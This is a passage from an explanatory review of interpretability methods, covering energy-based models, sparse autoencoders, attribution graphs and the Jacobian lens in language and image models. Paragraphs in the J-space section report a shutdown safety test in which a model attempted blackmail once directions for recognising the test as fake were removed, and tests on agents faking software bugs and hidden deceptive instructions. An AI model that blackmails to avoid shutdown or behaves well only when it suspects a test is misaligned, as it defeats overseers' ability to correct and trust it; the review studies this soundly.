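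One of their results is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they use six yes-or-no concepts and report 100 per cent class accuracy once all six are corrected. Six such concepts have only 64 possible combinations, so a classifier that receives nothing else can achieve this only if there are at most 64 classes. Xu and colleagues used 256 classes on the same photographs, with eight concepts.

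Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either energy-based design. EQ-CBM reached 79.3 per cent on the birds and the embedding model 79.0, well within the margin of error. In the same comparison, which used a smaller image network, the model of Xu and colleagues reached 77.1 per cent, this time behind the embedding model. Removing the energy function from EQ-CBM lowered its class accuracy by only about one point.

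Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, do without concept labels and give each part of the energy a fixed role. Their model predicts a response y, such as a purchase, from circumstances x. Its basic block is a utility, which is an energy with the sign reversed:

B(x, y) = λ₀ tanh(u(x, y)) − λ₁ max(0, c(x, y)) − λ₂ |t(x, y)|,

where u, c and t are polynomials that the model learns. One can read the block as an optimisation problem: make u as large as possible while keeping c at or below zero and t equal to zero. Because the three terms add up, the gap between two options divides exactly among them. If option P scores 0.6 and violates nothing, and option Q scores 0.9 but pays a penalty of 0.5 for a positive c, P wins by 0.2 because of that penalty.

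The names given to a single block's terms may not fit, even though the block has no concept scores through which information could leak. Ma and colleagues train a block on the Boston Housing data and interpret its terms as the preferences, budget and beliefs of a typical buyer. That data set describes neighbourhoods and their house prices, not individual purchases, so the buyer is an interpretation. Ma and colleagues prove that a smoother version of the model is identifiable under mild conditions, meaning that only one set of parameters fits the observed behaviour. This rules out rival readings within the model's own form, but the data could still have come from a process in which no buyer maximises anything. They also prove that a large enough stack of blocks can approximate any continuous, everywhere positive distribution of responses, so a good fit by such a stack is not evidence of optimisation.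 The blocks in deeper versions use simpler formulas, and Ma and colleagues accept that the interpretation becomes more qualitative.

### Energy models trained to imitate another model

Users of a closed language model cannot see its weights or gradients. A surrogate is a second model that learns to reproduce the closed model's behaviour, and researchers can differentiate through it.

Seyyedsalehi and colleagues use an energy network as a surrogate for models with many linked outputs, such as programs that attach several tags to a document. A word may affect the tag "finance" only because it affects the tag "banking", and methods that examine one tag at a time miss this indirect effect. The energy network learns to assign its lowest energy to the original model's outputs. An interpreter network then selects a few input features for one target output, and the program masks the rest and runs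 the original model again. In the new outputs, the program restores the target's original value. If this raises the energy, the selected features were not enough to preserve that value, and training penalizes the interpreter by the amount of the increase.

Seyyedsalehi and colleagues run artificial tests in which a known formula generates the outputs, so they know which features determine them. But the model they study is a network trained on those outputs, and they assume that it relies on the same features as the formula. An explanation's agreement with the formula is evidence about the network only if this assumption holds.

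Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues apply a similar idea to GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's closed language model, in *Interpreting Black-Box Large Language Models with Sentence-Level Energy Landscapes*. They train an energy network on 20,000 prompts and responses to give low energy to genuine pairs and high energy to mismatched pairs and to answers written by people or an older model. An interpreter then selects the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response.

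To test the selections, they gave GPT-4o-mini only the selected sentences and measured how closely its new response resembled the chosen sentence. They then repeated the test with only the remaining sentences. A good selection scores high in the first test and low in the second, so the gap between the two scores is large. They compared their method with LIME, which removes parts of the input at random and fits a simple linear formula to the results, and with asking language models directly to select the sentences.

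| Method | Selected sentences only | Remaining sentences only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.439 | 0.194 | 0.245 |
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.409 | 0.214 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own choice | 0.407 | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o's choice | 0.409 | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| Random choice | 0.231 | 0.377 | −0.146 |

The interpreter does much better than chance, worse than LIME, and about as well as asking GPT-4o-mini. Its advantage is that it needs no queries to the language model after training, while LIME needs about 50 for every prompt. Beyond 400 prompts, the interpreter uses fewer queries in total than LIME, even counting the 20,000 used in training.

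The test intervenes on GPT-4o-mini itself, so the interpreter goes beyond imitation in one respect, by identifying sentences that affect the response. It does not show how the language model uses them, and it may not have learned much that is specific to GPT-4o-mini. Ninety per cent of the weight in training goes to separating matched prompts and responses from mismatched ones, which a network could do for any competent author by learning which answers fit which questions. A version trained only to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's responses from those of other authors did worst at telling the cause of a response sentence from a related distractor, with 62 per cent accuracy against 92 for the final version. Another language model, Gemini, labelled the causes used in this comparison.

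Rezaee and colleagues concede that their results confirm "behavioral simulation rather than mechanistic alignment". To test for mechanistic alignment, researchers would need a language model with open weights, so that they could compare the surrogate's attributions with the model's internal signals.

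## What can be recovered from inside a large language model?

In a small RBM, a hidden unit's weights connect it directly to visible units whose meaning is known, so anyone can look up which pixels it responds to. The inputs and outputs of a unit deep inside a large language model are numbers with no such known meaning. Researchers therefore try to describe the model's internal activity using concepts people can name, then intervene on that activity to test whether the model depends on those concepts. So far this works for some behaviours and some prompts.

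### Why nobody can read the weights directly

Most language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes the residual stream as a transformer's central communication channel. The stream holds a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to these lists. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token's list separately with a large set of neurons.

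A neuron in a middle layer has one weight for each number in the residual stream. Each of those numbers is a sum of contributions from all the earlier layers, so the weight can't be interpreted without knowing what those layers contributed. The neuron's effect on the next token likewise depends on every later layer. Multiplying the weights of successive layers doesn't solve the problem, because neurons have thresholds and the attention patterns change with the text. The formula for effective couplings works because an RBM has only one hidden layer to sum out.

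Single neurons are also hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers inside the network for a given input), and an activation is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis and call a direction that stands for one concept a feature.

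Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. All three concepts affect the first neuron, so its value alone is ambiguous. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Measuring it along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, which is correct if we treat negative values as "absent". If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the measurements are 1, 1 and −2, so each concept appears at half its true strength. If all three are equally strong, the activation is zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore relies on most concepts being absent most of the time. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for many directions that barely overlap.

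The hypothesis doesn't fit every case. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent a number's size and its remainders in small subspaces of several dimensions each, and that keeping only those subspaces preserves much of a model's ability to add.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, researchers can try to learn the list with a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They record many activations at one place in the language model and train the SAE to reproduce them.

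The encoder takes an activation h and computes one value for each candidate feature, typically

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ),

where wᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ a learned bias. There are many more candidate features than numbers in h, but after training most of the zᵢ are zero for any one input. The list z is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

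‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

which penalises errors in the reconstruction and, with weight λ, large or numerous code values.

The penalty is necessary because a long list of directions allows many codes for the same activation. In the example with two neurons, the codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both reproduce (2, 0) exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which represents a single concept. The penalty also distorts the result. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at a value of 1.8 instead of 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction.

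Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes two of them. The TopK version keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and the JumpReLU version learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

No design guarantees that the learned features are the ones the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data made from 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 values per input, but 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. Language models have no list of true features to check against, so a researcher who chose a bad setting might not notice.

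Features can also be narrower than the concepts researchers are looking for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature for saying "during" that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. In a related failure, a specialised feature takes over part of a general one, which leaves a feature for something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent.

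### Naming features and testing the names

A person or another language model names a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely. The name is a guess and can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku to mean "the sum ends in 5", because that was true of the text after it. When they ran two-digit addition problems through the model, they found that the feature responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. The researchers could check all 10,000 addition problems, but no one can check every possible input for a feature that seems to mean "refusal" or "flattery".

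Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask that a description predict when the feature will be active on new text, including near misses like 37 + 58. Even then, the feature may accompany a behaviour without contributing to it, and researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out.

The simplest intervention changes one value in the sparse code and passes the decoder's output back to the language model. This changes two things at once, because the decoder's output also lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A cleaner version keeps the original activation and adds only the difference that the edit makes:

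h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where D holds all the feature directions and z′ is the edited code.

An edit that changes a model's answer can still mislead researchers about how the model produced its original answer. Suppose an activation has two parts, p and q. Later layers ignore p, which is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, and respond to q, which is 0 on both. If a researcher replaces the first activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's, the first activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because q has changed, although q played no part in either original answer. Makelov and colleagues constructed such a case in 2024, and Lamsiyah and colleagues use it to argue that a successful edit shows the edit's effect, which may differ from what the unedited model does.

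### Tracing a computation

Features describe what is present at one point in the model, but explaining an answer also requires showing how one feature leads to another. A transcoder helps with this. It resembles an SAE, except that it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can stand in for the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

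ŷ^ℓ = Σ W^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′,

summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ, where a^ℓ′ holds the feature activations at layer ℓ′ and W^(ℓ′→ℓ) the weights from those features to layer ℓ. Putting these predictions in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention layers.

To explain one answer, researchers run the original model on the prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed at their actual values and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Feature s contributes aₛ × wₛₜ to feature t, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the fixed paths between them. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.5 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for naming a capital and 0.3 from error nodes.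 Its input is 4.0, and we can trace all of it to these sources, much as we could with the energy gap in a classification RBM. The sum is exact only for this prompt and with attention held fixed.

The result is an attribution graph, which may have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, which makes the graph easier to follow but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score (out of 1) was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

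### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph contained a path for the two-step answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both fed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that did not depend on the intermediate step, so both suggested explanations were partly right.

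Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They fixed the names and groups of features beforehand, then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but had little effect on the capital-naming features, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. Suppressing the capital-naming features led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

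The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California as the intermediate step. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is better evidence than the suppression, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's activity at the edited values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the final answer. They also needed a stronger edit to change the answer for places outside the United States, which suggests that the step from Texas to Austin is partly specific to states.

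### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement model is also a rough copy. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder with 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. They don't give a matching rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For that model they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5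 per cent for the research model. In the graph of a single prompt, the output always matches the original exactly because error nodes add back whatever the features miss, so this match is no evidence that the features are right.

Interventions test the copy more directly. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the copy with error nodes, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over more layers, so claims about neighbouring steps are safer than claims about long chains.

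Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a separate kind of failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as correct. It omits how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

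When a graph does work, it may describe a mechanism that nobody would have written down as a rule. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit on one path and the approximate size of the sum on others, then combines them. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these digits.

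### The J-space

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that needs no trained dictionary. The method looks for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

They start from the gradient, which measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change it at the last layer. On a single text this mixes a concept's general tendency to come up in speech with the use the model happens to make of it there. So they average it over the current and later positions in a thousand texts:

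J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

What Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score by multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's normal output weights. The lens also yields one direction per token. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, so they define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a small number of them, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

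When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions with a random replacement from the same category. The replacement's answer became the most likely answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

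The "spider" direction could already contain some of the answer "8", since the lens is built from effects on output. Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as expected if the model uses "spider" to find the answer.

They also checked whether the J-space matters more than other activity that carries the same concept. They found each concept's direction without the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part in two tasks. In the first, the model thinks of an item in a category, such as a sport, and names it. A swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answers a two-step question, and a swap succeeds only if the new answer is the most likely one.

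| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item (%) | Two-step question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the concept | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The remainder contains about 93 per cent of a concept's variation in the naming task and at least 85 per cent in the two-step questions. Yet it has much less effect, and most of that effect disappears when the J-space can't change in response.

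Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a wide range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results.

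The researchers call the unaffected tasks automatic, by analogy with what people do without thinking. They note that the match with human intuition is loose and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as whatever works without the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks are unaffected, so only the results on tasks that fail could count for or against the theory.

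A training experiment tested the theory more strictly. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, teaching it to say different things when interrupted should also change its behavior when it is not interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted in the middle of tasks. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on summaries of work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, about role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, removing these directions reversed only part of the improvement.

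The lens can also reveal reasons for a model's behaviour that are not visible in the behaviour itself. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it processed the prompt. With the directions for these words removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, although it still refrained from blackmail in over 90 per cent of runs with the directions removed.

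The title refers to global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience and holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that language models share the brain's full architecture for this, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* likewise concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

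The lens can miss some of what a model is reasoning about. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In tests that swapped one argument for another, such as the country in a question about its capital or language, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across sixteen kinds of question, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Well-practised misbehaviour could also bypass the J-space, so a harmless-looking list of words doesn't show that a model is behaving well.

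### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have asked whether it does anything that simpler methods can't. They usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether a text is toxic, from a model's activations. They can train the probe on the raw activations or on the SAE's features.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in probing. In the same year, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, cast similar doubt on one apparent success. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, probes on SAE features had seemed to do better when they combined information from all the tokens of a text, but much of that advantage disappeared once Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probes on raw activations an equally good way of combining tokens.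 A more favourable study by Gallifant and colleagues had compared SAE features with raw activations from the last token only. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not fully explain the disagreement.

Probes on raw activations should do well because the activations contain all the information in an SAE's features. The SAE computes those features from the activation and discards what it can't reconstruct. The features could still help a small classifier by presenting the information in a more convenient form, for instance when there are few labelled examples.

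SAEs have also performed worse than a simpler method at controlling a model. In a benchmark that steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language, one method adds the average difference between activations for two languages to the model's activity. This scored 84.5 with raw activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two best settings used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the SAE.

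Researchers who continue the work can reply that both tests start from a concept someone has already chosen. A probe for toxicity requires labelled examples of toxicity, while an SAE produces a list of features without labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit Peng and colleagues with the argument that a reusable vocabulary of features can help with discovery even if it doesn't improve prediction.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example using transcoder features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the next line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Replacing them there with a feature for "green" changed the final word, and the same edit at any other position had no effect. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only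 when it reached the last word, and a probe for last-minute rhyming would not have found these earlier features. But the features appeared in only about half of the poems studied, and the researchers can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or the transcoder missed it.

The Jacobian lens weakens this reply, because it also finds planned rhymes without a trained dictionary. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" in Sonnet 4.5 at the start of the next line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme. The lens needs only one matrix for each layer. It can't find a concept that has no single-token name, or trace the connections between steps as an attribution graph does.

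Gurnee and colleagues still use SAEs to study what the lens misses. Most SAE features in Sonnet 4.5 lie largely outside the J-space, and many of those deal with grammar and bookkeeping. In the early part of the J-space's range, the features best aligned with it affected the next MLP layer more strongly than the lens directions themselves did. The researchers take this as a sign that these features are closer to the directions the model uses.

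## What can be recovered from inside a diffusion model?

A language model produces each token in a single pass through its network, so researchers can trace the token through one computation. A diffusion model that makes images runs the same network at every denoising step, and no single run determines the image. Researchers have adapted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and attribution graphs to these models. With both tools, they can often change an image in a chosen way while the model is generating it, but they can explain only parts of why an unedited image came out as it did.

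### One denoising step

A typical text-to-image model works on a compressed picture, a grid in which each position holds a list of numbers. The grid starts as random noise. At each step the network takes the current grid, the noise level and the prompt, and estimates the noise in the grid. The program subtracts some of that estimate and feeds the result back into the network. After the last step, a decoder turns the grid into pixels.

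In many models the prompt enters through cross-attention. For each image position i and prompt token k, a cross-attention layer computes a score sᵢₖ. A softmax over the tokens turns the scores into attention weights aᵢₖ, and position i receives the weighted sum Σₖ aᵢₖvₖ, where vₖ is a list of numbers that represents token k. If a position has a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 each for "red" and "couch", the weights are about 0.79 for "cat" and 0.11 for each of the others.

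Different steps determine different aspects of the image. Earlier research cited by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) in *One-Step is Enough* found that the layout forms first, then the content, and finally materials and style. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested this directly in *DifFRACT*. They suppressed the internal features for "cat" in FLUX.1 schnell, an open-weight model that needs only four steps, while it generated 36 images from 12 prompts. Suppressing them during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of the images, but suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. An explanation therefore has to be tied to a particular step, and each step's input already contains the effects of all the earlier ones.

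### Attention maps and editing directions

The first tools used quantities the network already computes. Tang and colleagues (2023) turned cross-attention weights into maps that link regions of an image to words in the prompt. A map for "cat" shows which positions drew on that word, but a large weight does not always mean a large effect. In the example above, "cat" has about seven times the weight of "red", but "red" still changes the position more if its numbers in v are ten times as large as those for "cat". The text encoder also mixes information between tokens, so the list for "couch" may already encode that the couch is red.

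Kwon and colleagues (2023) studied the U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid to a coarse one, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. They found that adding certain directions to the bottleneck's activations edits an attribute of the image. Because this is an intervention, it gives causal evidence that an attention map can't. But as Makelov and colleagues showed for language models, a successful edit may not reflect how the unedited network works.

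### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

An SAE shows which features are active in an image, and researchers can add or remove them. Surkov and colleagues applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. They switched off each block in turn and kept the four with the most visible effect on the image.

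For each of these blocks, the researchers trained an SAE on the block's update (its output minus its input) at every position of a 16×16 grid. Images from 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million updates per block. Each dictionary has 5,120 features, and the best version keeps 160 of them active at a time. Because the SAE treats each position separately, each feature has a map showing where in the image it is active. The researchers intervene by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the update at chosen positions.

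They examined the most active features for a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In block down.2.1, several features matched phrases of the prompt, and switching features off removed umbrellas, strings of lights or people in the background. Features in up.0.0 related to local details such as buttons and collars. Features in up.0.1 changed lighting, colour and texture, and produced only texture-like images when the prompt was empty. The fourth block, mid.0, was harder to interpret. Its features were active in recognisable places, such as the lower right part of faces, but editing them had very little effect, so a clear description of a feature does not always explain what it does.

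Surkov and colleagues also measured the effects on 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute pig and a cute bunny, with both images in a pair generated from the same starting noise. They selected the pairs by hand, keeping those where the relevant parts were present and correctly outlined. To turn the bunny into a pig, they ranked features by how much more active they were in the pig's run than in the bunny's, then moved the top ones into the bunny's run. A good edit brings the image closer to the new prompt while changing as little as possible. In eight of nine categories of edit, SAE features did this better than single neurons or a wholesale swap of the blocks' updates. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. The wholesale swap was also highly effective, so the SAE's main advantage is finer control.

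The program rarely selected features from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because that block had strong effects when they edited by hand. The test's design may explain this. Its two images share their noise and most of their prompt, so they probably have similar layouts, and a ranking based on differences would place layout features low.

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, but they still reconstructed the updates well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original model's 20 or more steps. After the first few steps, the active features at one step overlapped strongly with those at the next. The timing of an edit still mattered, because up.0.1 features began to take effect later than down.2.1 features.

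Classifier-free guidance complicates feature edits in multi-step models. At each step, the original Stable Diffusion XL makes one prediction c with the prompt and another prediction u without it, then combines them as u + w(c − u), where w is the guidance strength. Suppose w is 5 and a feature shifts a prediction by δ. Adding the feature to both predictions shifts the result by δ, while adding it only to the prediction with the prompt shifts the result by 5δ. Adding it to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the other shifts the result by 9δ, and Surkov and colleagues found that this version worked best. The same feature can therefore look powerful or useless depending on how researchers edit the two predictions.

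FLUX is a diffusion transformer, so it has no U-Net. Surkov and colleagues trained one SAE on its layer 18, with 12,288 features, 20 of them active at a time. Injecting features changed the images in recognisable ways, but they show only examples of this. They also added each feature at every layer from 18 onwards, so the edits don't test what layer 18 does by itself. Mazur and colleagues report that Shabalin and colleagues also found interpretable features in FLUX that they could use to steer it. Mazur and colleagues also describe a method called TIDE, which gives the SAE the denoising step as an extra input.

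### Tracing circuits in FLUX

Mazur and colleagues built attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell to show how features produce one another, following the method Ameisen and colleagues used for Claude. The network's first 19 blocks process the prompt and the image in separate streams, which exchange information only through a joint attention layer. The next 38 blocks process the two together.

The researchers trained transcoders to stand in for the MLP layers of the first 16 blocks. Each block has one MLP for text and one for the image, so there are 32 transcoders, each with 49,152 features. The transcoders also receive the denoising step as an input. When the researchers retrained some transcoders without this input, the image transcoders did about as well as before. The text transcoder at one layer had about twice the error, and at another layer it needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features.

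A graph explains a single number, the input that a chosen feature receives at one layer, position and step. As in the graphs for Claude, the method holds the attention weights fixed, so the number is exactly the sum of a constant and contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, prompt tokens and the noisy image. One backward pass through the network gives all the contributions.

An image feature can be active at any of 1,024 positions, so a raw graph for one feature has about 10,000 nodes. Mazur and colleagues sum each feature's contributions over all positions and remove the least influential parts, which leaves about 310 nodes. Summing can hide the influence of a feature that raises the target from one position and lowers it from another. Each graph takes about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU.

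The transcoders are an imperfect copy. With all 32 in place and no corrections for their errors, the final compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals over 512 prompts. The images kept their overall composition, but textures and small objects differed. The researchers also checked 30 targets while deciding how large the graphs should be. The predicted size of one feature's effect on another had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 with the effect of removing the feature from the original model.

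Earlier features account for 84 per cent of the number that a graph explains for text features, but only 46 per cent for image features. In the image case, error nodes account for another 30 per cent and the raw inputs for 12 per cent, while the rest falls below the method's thresholds or is lost in pruning. The graphs are therefore less complete on the image side, where the picture is formed.

### Red stop signs and missing cats

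Across 20 image features, the prompt's share of the attribution fell from 90 per cent at the first step to 5 per cent at the last. This fits the experiment in which suppressing "cat" features at late steps had no effect. The related model FLUX.1 dev showed a similar shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image's share rose to only 64 per cent, so the prompt kept its influence for longer.

Colour errors are the best-tested case. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX usually draws a red one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red regions, features for red things on the words "stop sign" increase its activation more than features for "white" reduce it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed this image feature together with three text features from the graph. To check that the graph had helped, they also chose the three text features by other methods. One annotator labelled 240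 images per method without knowing which method had produced each image.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Still red (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus three most distinctive against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus three often active together with red | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
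| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph produced the right colour more often than the "active together" method, but the difference is not statistically significant. The graph also destroyed fewer objects, but that difference shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 when a vision-language model labelled the same images. The graph destroyed the object in all 30 images for one prompt, a blue strawberry, but in only about three of the 210 images for the other seven prompts.

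Graphs also revealed features that inhibit a concept. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and has negative connections to cat features. Suppressing dog features alone turned the dog into a cat in 3 per cent of images, and inverting the anti-cat text feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36 per cent. A list of the most active dog features would not have shown this inhibition. The combined edit used different strengths from the single edits, though, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

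When the prompt asks for a room without a cat, FLUX usually draws the cat anyway. Its text stream contains features for emptiness that respond to "without", but amplifying them raised the share of images without a cat only from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the information about emptiness is present but doesn't reach the image stream, though they don't identify what blocks it.

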